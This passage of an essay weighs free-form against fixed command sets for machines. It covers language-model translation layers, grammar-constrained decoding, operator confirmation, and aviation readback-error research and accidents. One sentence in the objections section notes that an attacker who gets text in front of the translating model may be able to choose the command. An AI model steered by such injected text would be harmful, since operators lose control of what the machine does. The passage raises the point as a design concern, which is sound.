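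Researchers don't always take this into account when they decide how often a robot should ask. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, found that household robots in a simulation gave better help when they could ask before acting. They scored the robots by

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. This scoring may be reasonable for a household robot that fetches things, where a wrong guess is little worse than a question. For a crane, where a wrong guess could be much worse, it would favor the less suitable machine.

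The household robots could also ask only a limited number of questions, and after that they acted on their best guess. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't ask any. The Orchestrator guidance requires the software to keep working when the connection is intermittent and to prevent "false assumptions of control", so the software's designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it is unsure and can't ask. If it guesses, it may attack the wrong thing, and if it waits, its operator is no better off than one using a constrained language that lacks the command they need.

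## The case for translating free-form instructions into a fixed command set

With a translation layer, operators can give instructions in their own words while the machine still accepts only listed commands. An operator in the freight yard might say "take this round to twelve, and go easy". A language model turns that into "DELIVER BAY 12 SLOW", and a parser checks that it is one of the vehicle's 720 commands. The vehicle may then ask the operator to confirm the command before it moves. If the model produces anything that isn't on the list, the parser rejects it and the vehicle stays where it is. OpenAI's planned role in the drone challenge is this kind of translation.

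Operators no longer have to memorise the command list, and engineers can still test how the vehicle carries out every command. They can't test every sentence the model might have to translate, so the case for this compromise depends on how often the model picks the wrong command and whether anyone notices.

### Forcing a model to follow a grammar

Software can enforce the list while the model is writing. In grammar-constrained decoding, it sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero before it picks the next one. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability is

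$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A.$$

The result is always a well-formed command, even when no command fits. Suppose the operator asks the vehicle to push a burning trailer clear, and each verb is a single token. The model gives 95% to PUSH, which isn't on the list, 3% to COLLECT and 2% to the other listed verbs. After the software removes PUSH and rescales the rest, COLLECT has 60%. The rescaling hides the evidence in the original probabilities that none of the listed verbs was a good match. To avoid this, designers can add a command such as NONE OF THESE to the grammar, or let the model write freely and check its answer afterwards.

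*Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* describes an industrial system that checks a language model's output after it is generated. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on 590 annotated robot commands, turns an instruction into a draft list of "frames", which are actions such as Taking or Bringing, and fills in their "elements", such as the object and the destination. Conventional software then replaces synonyms with standard names and checks the draft against a grammar. The grammar allows seven kinds of element in a Bringing frame, including a source, a goal and a manner.

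If the draft fails, the software first tries keeping the valid frames and discarding unexpected elements. If that doesn't produce a valid command, it applies the rules strictly and sends the model an error report with a request to try again. After a limited number of failed attempts, it outputs an empty list, so the robot has nothing to carry out.

When a machine is dangerous, discarding the parts of an instruction that don't fit the command frame is a questionable way to make the instruction valid. If the operator adds "unless someone is in the way" and the frame has no place for a condition, the software could delete the condition and pass on the rest as a valid command. Rejecting the whole instruction would be safer.

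The researchers compared the full system with three simpler ones on 66 commands that they had kept out of the training data. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| System | Matched the reference command | Well formed but different | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B with fine-tuning | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Grammar alone | 14 | 33 | 19 |
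| Fine-tuned model plus grammar | 32 | 18 | 16 |

Adding the grammar to the fine-tuned model raised the number of matches from 24 to 32 but barely changed how often the system produced nothing. A larger, more recent model would probably do much better. Some test sentences were polite requests or questions, which the model tended to answer conversationally.

The 18 well-formed commands that differed from the reference matter most for safety because they passed every check, though not all of them were dangerous. The researchers also scored partial matches by dividing the number of details the two commands share by the number of distinct details in either. Eleven of the 18 scored at least 75%, but this score does not measure danger. A command to bring the laptop to the table instead of the couch shares two of the four distinct details in the pair and scores 50%. A command that says "the laptop"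 where the reference says "laptop" would also score 50%, though the robot would presumably do the right thing.

The reference commands are not always complete either. One training example pairs "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch" with a single action, which brings the laptop to the couch but omits the book. A model that learned to leave out the book would be scored as correct.

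### Plans built from permitted steps

A list of single commands is too limited for many jobs, so some translation layers let the model combine permitted steps into a plan. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) does this for groups of simulated robots, using behaviour trees. Each branch of a behaviour tree ends in an action, such as approaching a target, or a condition, such as whether the path is clear. Other nodes control the order in which branches run. A Sequence node runs its branches one after another, and a Fallback node tries the next branch if the last one failed.

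CommandSwarm first translates spoken or written commands into English. A language model then screens them for safety and rejects any it classifies as unsafe or unrelated to the robots. Another model receives the remaining commands with a complete list of permitted actions and conditions, and writes a behaviour tree in XML. A parser rejects the tree if the XML is malformed, if a required part is missing or if any step is not on the list.

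Majeed and Majid fine-tuned a model with ten billion parameters on 2,063 synthetic pairs of instructions and trees, then tested it on 50 new instructions. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the parser accepted none of the original model's trees and 72% of the fine-tuned model's. With two examples in the prompt, it accepted 94% of the original model's trees and 98% of the fine-tuned model's.

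These figures measure how often the model wrote something the robots could run. A tree could pass the parser because it contains only permitted steps, yet tell the robots to signal success before they start looking for the target. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that a tree the parser accepts may not do what the user meant, and they leave scoring the trees by task success to future work. They also did not test the safety classifier separately. For real robots, they recommend further safeguards, including emergency stops and operator approval of sensitive tasks.

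Models can also combine valid steps into a faulty plan. *VerifyLLM* (2025) found missing, superfluous and wrongly ordered actions in plans from five very small models, with an average of seven to ten superfluous actions per plan. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but a list of permitted steps doesn't prevent them. Allowing combinations also brings back the testing problem, because engineers can't test every tree of steps, even if they can test each step.

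### Rules about what happens over time

Some instructions set a rule for the whole job. "Never enter the yard until the gate is shut" is one, and engineers can write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Its symbols include $\Box$ for "always", $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until". The rule about the gate becomes

$$\neg\,\mathit{in\_yard}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \mathit{gate\_shut},$$

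which means that the vehicle is not in the yard at any time before the gate is shut. A program called a model checker can then test whether a mathematical model of the vehicle could ever break the rule. Few operators can write such formulas, so researchers have built software to translate them from English.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, divide the translation into three steps. Take their example, "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." The software first replaces the two tasks with placeholders, then translates the sentence's structure into $\Diamond(p_1 \land \Diamond p_2)$, meaning that $p_1$ eventually happens and $p_2$ happens then or later. The last step, grounding, connects the placeholders to actions and objects that the robot's software recognises:

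$$\Diamond(\mathit{search}(\mathit{backpack}) \land \Diamond\,\mathit{deliver}(\mathit{backpack}, \mathit{loading\_dock})).$$

Grounding is difficult because people's words for things differ from the names in the software, as with "bookbag" and "backpack". GinSign picks the action first, which determines what types of object it considers. In the warehouse tests, it chose among 5 actions and 82 objects and places.

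English and colleagues used two scores. Logical equivalence measures whether the formula with placeholders has the same meaning as the reference formula. Grounded logical equivalence also requires the right actions and objects. On warehouse instructions, an earlier system, Lang2LTL, scored 100% on the first measure and 38.8% on the second, so about six in ten of its rules had the right structure but the wrong actions or objects. GinSign also scored 100% on logical equivalence, and its grounded scores were 95.0% on warehouse instructions, 98.3% on traffic-light instructions and 93.4% on search and rescue.

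Both scores compare a formula with a reference formula, so they don't measure whether a robot obeyed the rule or whether the reference captured what a real speaker would have meant. The high scores also depend on training with the vocabulary of the place where the system will work. When English and colleagues trained the grounding model on only the other two settings, its F1 score for picking out warehouse objects, which counts both misses and false matches, fell from 94% to about 65%. A yard that bought such a system would need to train it on the yard's own names and test it again when those names changed.

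### Valid but wrong commands

A parser guarantees that the vehicle receives a command it can carry out, but not that the command is what the operator meant, because it never compares the two. Checks against the machine state can stop some wrong commands, such as sending the vehicle to a full bay, but not sending it to the wrong empty bay.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose operators give the freight vehicle 1,000 instructions, and the translation layer turns 10 of them into valid but wrong commands. The parser accepts all 10. The operators have to confirm each command before the vehicle moves, and they catch 6 of the mistakes, so the vehicle carries out the other 4. With $N$ instructions, a share $w$ of wrong translations and a share $c$ of those caught,

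$$N \times w \times (1 - c) = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.6) = 4.$$

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a better translator may help less than expected. Operators in the example see 99 correct commands for every wrong one, so they might naturally start approving them without looking. If the developers halve mistranslations to 5, but operators become so used to correct commands that they catch only 30% of the wrong ones, the vehicle still carries out 3.5 wrong commands on average, almost as many as before.

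How bad the 4 mistakes are depends on what went wrong. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that evaluations should not count all errors equally. A wrong callsign can give a clearance to the wrong aircraft, and a wrong runway can send an aircraft where another is landing, while other errors matter much less. In the yard, delivering a trailer to the wrong empty bay wastes a few minutes, but translating "go easy" as FAST could kill someone.

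### Showing the operator what will happen

The number of mistakes operators catch depends partly on what they can check. For example, an operator might say "bring me the trailer from twelve", and the translation layer might produce DELIVER BAY 12 SLOW instead of COLLECT BAY 12 SLOW.

A readback would repeat "bring me the trailer from twelve", and the operator would hear the right words and say yes. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) includes an aviation example of a complete readback, in which a pilot told to turn right onto heading 270 has to repeat the action, direction, heading and callsign. Software can repeat all four correctly and still send the wrong command.

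A back-brief might read "I will take this trailer to bay 12 and leave it there", which lets the operator notice if the direction is wrong. This works only if the wording comes from the command's stored entry and not from the operator's sentence.

People can still approve a bad plan that reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, much like a long back-brief, before carrying it out in a simulation. Editing the plan and intervening during the task helped people fix imperfect plans and mistakes in execution, but it did not teach them when to trust the agent, apparently because wrong plans looked plausible. This involvement also took considerable mental effort, and in some tasks people's edits made the plan worse.

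Formal rules are even harder to check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether rules in temporal logic would ensure that a simulated team won a game of capture the flag. People chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules, and when a rule allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they also tended to be overconfident. The result is a strong reason not to ask a yard operator to approve GinSign's formulas, but it is little evidence about confirming a short command such as "DELIVER BAY 12 SLOW", because the rules in the study contained between 17 and 49 symbols.

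A display can show the consequences of the command instead of describing them. For the mistaken DELIVER, a map would show the trailer ending up in bay 12. The best evidence on displays comes from air traffic control, where speech recognition software enters controllers' spoken commands into the computer system. In *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2023), 14 controllers directed simulated aircraft on the ground at Frankfurt Airport. The software drew each taxi route on the screen, with symbols where an aircraft had to stop or give way. Controllers could correct or undo an entry but otherwise didn't have to do anything.

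During the trial, the software recognised 88.7% of commands correctly, and controllers reported that they could always see whether there was an error. They also said it worked about equally well whether or not they kept to standard phraseology. It did worst on orders to give way, which people phrase in many ways. In earlier simulations, when the software made more mistakes, one complaint was that controllers had to check everything whenever they spoke.

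Controllers don't notice every error, however. The Frankfurt paper cites a study of approach control in which about 4% of spoken commands were still wrong or missing in the system after controllers made corrections, compared with roughly 10% when they entered everything by hand. *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) reports that speech recognition software got 92.5% of commands right, which leaves 7.5% wrong or missing before correction. If the 4% and 7.5% figures cover the same commands, controllers corrected about half of the errors, not far from the 6 in 10 in the invented example.

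Checking automatic entries took air traffic controllers much less time than making them by hand. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*, report that with speech recognition support, the time controllers spent on manual entries over 14 hours of simulation fell from 12,800 seconds to 405. But these controllers were checking a record of what they had told a pilot, and real pilots act on what they hear. A driverless vehicle receives only the translated command, so any error the operator misses directly affects how it moves.

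Robot programmers can preview a whole program, not just a route. *RoboCritics* (2026) lets users replay a simulation of the generated program before the robot runs it, while automatic "critics" flag problems and offer fixes. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that some errors in industrial programs, including the height at which a robot released an object, appeared only when the program ran in a simulator. A back-brief would probably have missed them. Users can catch some faults by watching a plan. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), they rejected three illogical or incoherent changes that a language model had made, though that count excludes any faults that nobody noticed.

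For a vehicle in a yard, a map of the planned route with a short fixed description seems best. But a display does not help an operator who is looking elsewhere, and a simulation shows only the problems that its model of the yard includes.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of constrained commands can object that translation brings back the problem they wanted to remove. The operator's sentence is still ambiguous, a language model still interprets it, and an attacker who can get text in front of the model may be able to choose the command. Translation does limit the damage, because even a manipulated model can only select from commands that engineers have tested. That limit is much more useful in a yard, where the worst command is a slow trip to the wrong bay, than for a weapon, where one of the valid commands is to fire.

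They can also ask why operators who know the commands well enough to confirm them shouldn't just say them. Recognising a command is easier than recalling it. A new operator who would never think of "REVERSE 2 SLOW" can probably tell that it is what they meant. Experienced operators could skip the language model and say the listed command directly, since the parser would accept it.

Responsibility is less clear than when operators write the commands themselves. The system can log the original sentence, the translated command and the operator's answer, so an investigator can see where a mistake arose. But a manufacturer could point to the operator's "yes" as proof that the operator was at fault, even if the operator had to approve hundreds of commands that day.

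Supporters of free-form instructions will object that the vehicle still has no command for pushing the burning trailer, however accurately the model interprets the request. Designers can recover some of the lost meaning by adding adjustable settings. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to turn safety instructions for a mobile robot into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. "Be extra careful near stairs" becomes a set of numbers, and separate software adjusts the robot's movements to satisfy them.

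The model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other 8, so it made no silent mistakes. The 60 attempts were 12 instructions repeated five times each, which is too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent. Settings also cannot supply a missing action. In the fire case, a translation layer can at most report immediately that it has no command for pushing, so the operator doesn't waste time rephrasing the order.

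Confirmation also takes time, which people may not have in an emergency, so designers can require it only for commands that could do serious harm. A stop order should take effect immediately. For an action that is easy to reverse, the vehicle can start while the display offers an undo button, as the Frankfurt system did when it handed an aircraft over to another controller. With fewer requests to approve, operators might read each one more carefully.

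A translation layer can also request clarification, and a closed command set makes it easier to decide when. The calibration method that Yuan and colleagues used on ten possible movements could work on a list of commands, with the vehicle prompting the operator to choose whenever more than one command stays above the threshold. The prompt "Collect from bay 12, or deliver to it?" would expose the mistake in the earlier example without relying on the operator to spot it. But the prompt would appear only if the model gave the right command a probability above the threshold.

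## Whether standard phrases reduce errors between people

If fixed phrases prevent misunderstandings between pilots and air traffic controllers, designers have some reason to expect a similar benefit when one of the two is a machine. Researchers have looked for the effect in recordings of real radio traffic and in experiments with pilots. Uncorrected mistakes are rare in the recordings, but researchers can't tell from them how much the fixed phrases contribute to that.

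### What the recordings count

In the early 1990s, the US aviation regulator paid for a series of studies in which former controllers and pilots listened to tapes and noted every readback that differed from the instruction. Cardosi (1993), *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, covers 47 hours of tape from eight centres that handle aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 readback errors in 3,576 clearances (about 0.8%), and controllers failed to notice three of them. Cardosi (1994), *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, covers 48 hours from ten airport towers. Pilots made 19 readback errors in 8,444 messages (about 0.2%), and controllers failed to notice seven.

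Other researchers often cite these studies for two round numbers. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) write in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that about 40% of readback errors in the tower go uncorrected. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) write in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* that each frequency has about one readback error an hour. That rate is somewhat high, since the tapes work out at 0.6 an hour for centres and 0.4 for towers.

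In both settings, about one message in 1,200 led to an error that the controller missed. The close match is probably luck, because the rates are based on only three errors in one setting and seven in the other. Some misunderstandings also would not show up on the tapes, because tower pilots answered about a third of messages with only a word such as "roger" or a microphone click, which would not reveal that they had misheard.

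A later study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), found far more errors. It covered about 50 hours of radio communications from five of the busiest US facilities for approaching and departing aircraft, and 6.2% of readbacks contained errors. According to Chen and colleagues, controllers left 92% of those errors uncorrected.

Strict scoring explains much of the apparent rise in pilots' errors over those ten years. The researchers scored a readback as faulty if the pilot left out part of a number or a key word, so "eighty on the speed" was an error when the controller had said "one eight zero". Omissions made up 64% of all errors. Under more lenient scoring, the error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%. Controllers presumably let most of the omissions pass because they could tell that the pilot had understood.

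The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The same team's study of flights between airports, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), classed 71% of pilots' responses as faulty, but only 4.0% contained a wrong or transposed item. The other faulty responses only left something out.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they designed software to warn controllers about readback errors. They tested it on instructions to stop short of a runway. A rule requiring pilots to repeat both the instruction and the runway would have flagged 21 readbacks, about one in ten. The researchers thought controllers would not tolerate that many alerts. Requiring pilots to repeat only one of the two would have removed 12 of them.

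Strict scoring can distort a test of phraseology because it counts some non-standard wording as an error. In the 2006 study, about a quarter of the errors consisted of leaving out or replacing a key word, such as saying "two hundred and ten degrees" for "heading two one zero". A researcher who scored readbacks this way would find that non-standard wording is associated with errors even if every pilot had understood every message.

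### Long messages and wrong numbers

The clearest pattern in the recordings concerns the length of messages. Prinzo and colleagues counted the topics in each message, such as heading, altitude and speed. If a pilot had the same chance $p$ of an error on each topic, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a message with $k$ topics would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ set to the 3.8% that they found for messages on a single topic, the formula gives the last column below.

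| Topics in the message | Messages | Readbacks with an error | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,049 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 3,252 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1,282 | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 576 | 25.7% | 14.5% |

Up to three topics, pilots did slightly better than the formula predicts. With four topics they did much worse, which suggests that the messages had begun to exceed what they could hold in memory. In their 2009 report, the researchers recommended a limit of three topics per message. But the effect of length appeared only among pilots approaching to land. These pilots are busy preparing for the landing, and their clearances often include conditions that are easy to leave out of a readback, such as keeping to a speed until a certain point.

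Cardosi's tapes also show mixed results. Between airports, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. In tower communications, length made little difference, and pilots made no errors reading back the longest messages, which had nine or more pieces. Cardosi suggests that pilots talking to a tower often know what is coming, because they have heard the controller talking to other aircraft and know the airport's routine.

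People can also mishear a clearly worded instruction because they expect a different one. One controller told a pilot, "change runway, one six left, cleared to land", and the pilot, who had been expecting the usual instruction to land on the parallel runway, read back "one six right".

This example is also typical in that the error was in a detail that standard phraseology leaves open. A standard phrase fixes words like "heading" and "contact", but the controller has to fill in a number or a name. At least 18 of the 27 errors in the 1993 study concerned numbers, 11 of them radio frequencies. In ten hours of tape from June 2016, frequency changes still accounted for most readback errors (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control Center*).

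A pilot who hears "one two zero" when the controller said "one eight zero" has still received a valid instruction, as has the freight vehicle sent to bay 13 instead of bay 12. Sending the instruction as text avoids mishearing, although Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can still misread one. Text would also keep a machine from mishearing instructions, whether its vocabulary was closed or open.

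### Why the recordings can't isolate the phrases

Everyone on the tapes had trained in the same phraseology, so there is no comparison group of pilots and controllers doing the same work in plain language. The low error rate is the joint result of the phrases, the training, the readbacks and the routine nature of most flights, and any of these could be the main cause.

The next best thing would be to compare standard with non-standard messages on the same tapes. Cardosi's analysts found non-standard phraseology in three of the 27 errors between airports, and in none of the 97 errors and requests for repetition in the towers. But nobody counted how often non-standard phrases occurred in messages that caused no trouble, so Cardosi warns against concluding from these figures that wording hardly matters.

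A short calculation shows why the missing count matters. Let $e$ be the share of errors that involve non-standard wording and $b$ its share of all messages. The risk of an error with non-standard wording, relative to standard wording, is

$$R=\frac{e/b}{(1-e)/(1-b)}.$$

Here $e$ is 3/27, or 11%. If 2% of all messages were non-standard, $R$ would be about 6, and non-standard wording would look dangerous. If 11% were non-standard, $R$ would be 1, meaning no difference. If 30% were, $R$ would be about 0.3, and non-standard wording would look safer. With only three cases, $R$ would be very uncertain even if $b$ were known exactly.

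Another problem with the three cases is that the non-standard wording was the pilot's. In the one Cardosi prints, the pilot was told to fly heading 180 and replied, "Hey, understand 1-2-0 on the heading." The pilot had misheard the number before replying, so the wording of the reply can't have caused the error.

Even a large, careful count would be hard to interpret, because people tend to stop using standard phrases when something unusual happens. One tower controller on the tapes gave a long instruction that began "Taxi down the runway, turn left at Dixie" to get an aircraft with a generator fault back to the gate. If the pilot had made a mistake, the cause could have been the wording, the seven pieces of information in the message, or the distraction of the fault. Accident reports that mention phraseology are hard to interpret for the same reason.

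### Experiments on pilots' memory

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the wording while keeping the situation the same. Wynne and Emery (2026), in *A glimpse into the expert lexicon*, tested 42 pilots with more than 200 hours of training, all native speakers of British English. The pilots listened online to recorded instructions over the background noise of a control tower. Some instructions used standard phrases, such as "Remain this frequency", while others used everyday wording, such as "Stay on this frequency". After each instruction, a word appeared, and the pilot pressed a key to say whether the instruction had included it. A second group of 54 people with no knowledge of aviation did the same task.

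The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Word on the screen | Pilots, standard | Pilots, non-standard | Others, standard | Others, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was in the instruction | 6.1% | 15.7% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Was not in the instruction | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Pilots were wrong more than twice as often after non-standard wording as after standard wording when the word had been in the instruction, but the wording made little difference when it had not. The wording also had no effect on response time, which averaged about 1.7 seconds for both, with an estimated difference of under four milliseconds.

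Part of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the words themselves. The everyday words were shorter and much more common than the standard ones, and many were small words such as "can", "when" and "over", which are easy to forget. The second group gives a rough idea of how much this mattered, since people who don't know the phraseology have no reason to expect one version over the other. They too made more errors after the non-standard version, but only by 3 percentage points. Subtracting their gap from the pilots' gap leaves

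$$(15.7-6.1)-(16.5-13.5)=6.6$$

percentage points that may be due to the pilots' training. The estimate is rough because the groups differed in other ways. The pilots took much longer to answer, for example.

With non-standard instructions, pilots did about as badly as people who knew nothing about aviation. They did better at recognising words when those words came from phrases they had practised. This suggests that a fixed phrase helps listeners who have learned it much more than those who haven't. It also suggests that constrained commands are better suited to machines whose trained operators use them every day than to machines that anyone might have to command.

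The test measured memory for words, not understanding. A pilot who hears "Stay on this frequency" may remember it as "remain", the word pilots use, and then deny having heard STAY. That counts as an error even though the pilot knows what to do. Showing REMAIN after "Stay on this frequency" and counting how many pilots wrongly say they heard it would help test this explanation. The paper describes this pairing as part of the design, but its list of materials pairs the sentence with DUE, so the results can't rule the explanation out. Wynne and Emery conclude that departures from standard phraseology can increase misunderstanding even among professionals. That may well be true, but their result shows only that pilots remember the exact words less well when the phrasing isn't standard.

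*Evidence for the interaction of global and local knowledge in expectation* (Wynne, Cheng and Emery, 2026) describes a related experiment in which 25 pilots and controllers listened to sentences such as "ILS category two not available due equipment failure", with the last word sometimes replaced by "damage" or "paper". The N400, an electrical brain response that is stronger when a word fits its context badly, was stronger for "damage" than for "failure" and strongest for "paper". By 600 to 700 milliseconds after the word began, responses to the three words no longer differed. Experts evidently notice a single non-standard word within half a second, but they may recover from it soon afterwards.

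### Experiments on speed and number format

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Standard Aviation Phraseology Design* (Zhang, 2025) used a task closer to real flying. An experienced controller helped to pick out messages from real radio traffic that departed from the standard in grammar, vocabulary or meaning. Forty French-speaking pilots heard these messages and standard ones. They pressed the space bar once they understood a message, then read it back or replied, and carried out the instruction in a flight simulator.

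Pilots took longer to react to the non-standard messages (p = 0.0497). If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance in about one experiment in twenty. The result is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a few different responses could have put it above. Zhang's one-page abstract also reports that non-standard messages led to several interpretations of what the controller meant, but it doesn't give the number of wrong interpretations. It also omits the length of the delay, so it is unclear whether the delay was long enough to matter to a pilot.

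Zhang found an effect on speed and Wynne and Emery didn't, but they timed different things. Zhang measured the time until pilots felt they had understood the message. Wynne and Emery started timing only when the test word appeared, after the sentence had ended, so pilots who needed an extra moment to understand "Stay on this frequency" could have taken it before the timing began. The listeners also differed, and a French pilot may know the standard phrase better than its everyday equivalents, while a native English speaker has used "stay" since childhood. Zhang's messages also departed from the standard in more ways, including some that were ambiguous, whereas most of Wynne and Emery's substitutes kept the meaning.

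Neither experiment reports how often pilots did the wrong thing, or how many mistakes would have remained after a controller had listened to the readback. More importantly for the design of command languages, both experiments surprised pilots with nonstandard phrases after they had spent years learning the standard ones, so the results don't show that the standard phrases are inherently better. Pilots may do worse with "stay" because they have learned "remain", and a profession that had settled on "stay" might do just as well.

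A designer writing a command list from scratch needs to know which of two wordings works better when neither is already standard. Prinzo and Morrow (2002), in *Improving Pilot/Air Traffic Control Voice Communication in General Aviation*, tested one such choice. While flying a simulator, 12 private and other non-airline pilots heard numbers in groups, as in "forty-one-hundred", and another 12 heard "four-thousand-one-hundred". They found only limited evidence that grouping helped the pilots remember the numbers. With only 12 pilots hearing each format, they could have missed a moderate effect, but the result gives no reason to think that the exact format matters a great deal.

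### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate the effect of standard phrases from the effect of being used to them, researchers would have to study people who have never learned them. They could recruit pairs of beginners and have one person direct a simulated vehicle while the other drives it. Half the pairs, chosen at random, would learn a set of fixed phrases. The other half would spend the same number of hours practising the same jobs in their own words, with advice to be brief and specific. If the first group practised more, it might make fewer errors because of the extra training rather than the phrases.

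Half of each group would also use readbacks, and every pair would get both short and long instructions. Comparing all eight combinations would show how much each measure contributes and whether readbacks make fixed phrases redundant. Some of the jobs should include an event that the phrases don't cover, because a test limited to foreseen situations would not reveal the main drawback of a closed list.

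The researchers should count wrong actions as well as wrong words. Similarly, in a 1990s experiment by Bürki-Cohen, which the Flight Safety Foundation (1998) describes, airline pilots read clearances back and set the values on a mock control panel, without taking notes. The vehicle experiment would mainly measure how often the driver carried out something the speaker hadn't meant, and secondarily the time taken.

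Accidents are too rare to show whether standard phrases reduce errors. Chen and colleagues estimate that uncorrected readback errors led to 129 cases of aircraft being on a US runway without authorisation over six years, or about one for every 40 million commands. They assume one readback error an hour on each tower frequency, which is more than twice the rate on Cardosi's tower tapes. No plausible correction to the estimate would make such events common enough to study in a simulator.

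Wrong actions would be frequent enough. Suppose they follow 2% of instructions in plain language ($p_1$) and 1% of those in fixed phrases ($p_2$). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

instructions. The real number would be higher, because some pairs make more mistakes than others and their instructions are not independent. If each pair handled 50 instructions and the correlation between outcomes within a pair were 0.05, the total would rise by a factor of $1+49\times0.05=3.45$, to about 8,000 instructions, or 160 pairs in each group. That is a large experiment, but much cheaper than building a fleet of machines around an untested assumption. Comparing all eight combinations with the same precision would take more pairs.

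At the end, each group should also receive some instructions in the other group's style. If the pairs who learned fixed phrases made fewer mistakes with them than the other pairs made in plain language, the restriction itself would account for some of the benefit. If both groups did equally well in their practised style and worse in the other, the benefit would come from consistency, and operators might get it from any shared way of speaking they practised often enough.

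## How standard phrases fail

Accident investigations show in detail how a message can fail, though they can't show how often fixed phrases prevent mistakes. Investigators usually have radio recordings, and often cockpit recordings, so they can compare a speaker's exact words with what the listener did next. A designer can then ask whether a machine in the listener's place would have made the same mistake or rejected the message, and what problems the rejection would have caused.

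### Non-standard wording at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, killing 583 people, the most in any aviation accident. The KLM aircraft had been waiting at one end of the runway while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it. The crews could not see each other's aircraft, and the controller could not see either one.

A departing crew needs two clearances, one for its route after take-off and one to take off. KLM's first officer told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its route. The controller gave the route, which included a right turn "after take-off", but did not clear the aircraft to take off. The captain began the take-off while the first officer was reading the route back, and the first officer ended the readback with "We are now at take-off."

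The controller thought the KLM aircraft was in position and waiting, and replied "OK" and, after a pause, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you." At the same time, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a squeal. KLM's flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and carried on.

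Spain's investigators listed the captain's decision to take off without clearance first among the causes, and the wording as a contributing factor. They called the controller's "OK" incorrect but irrelevant, because the KLM aircraft had already been rolling for about six and a half seconds. They recommended standard, unequivocal language and asked controllers not to use the word "take-off" in route clearances. Under today's rules, pilots and controllers say "take-off" only when they give, read back or cancel a take-off clearance, and say "departure" at other times.

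This rule reserves a word for the one message in which it is dangerous. A pilot who hears only "departure" through the static has no reason to start the takeoff roll. Designers of a command language could likewise use the verb for a dangerous action only in the command to perform it.

If a machine that moved only on an exact take-off clearance had been flying the KLM aircraft, it would have stayed where it was, with a short delay. A language model might have made the same mistake as the crew, because the controller's message mentioned take-off and reached an aircraft that was ready to go. Replacing the controller with a parser would have helped less. It would have rejected "We are now at take-off" and asked the crew to repeat it, but the aircraft was already accelerating and the Pan Am call might have drowned out the request.

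### "Number one" at Haneda

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus touched down at Tokyo's Haneda airport and struck a Japan Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives the radio exchange second by second.

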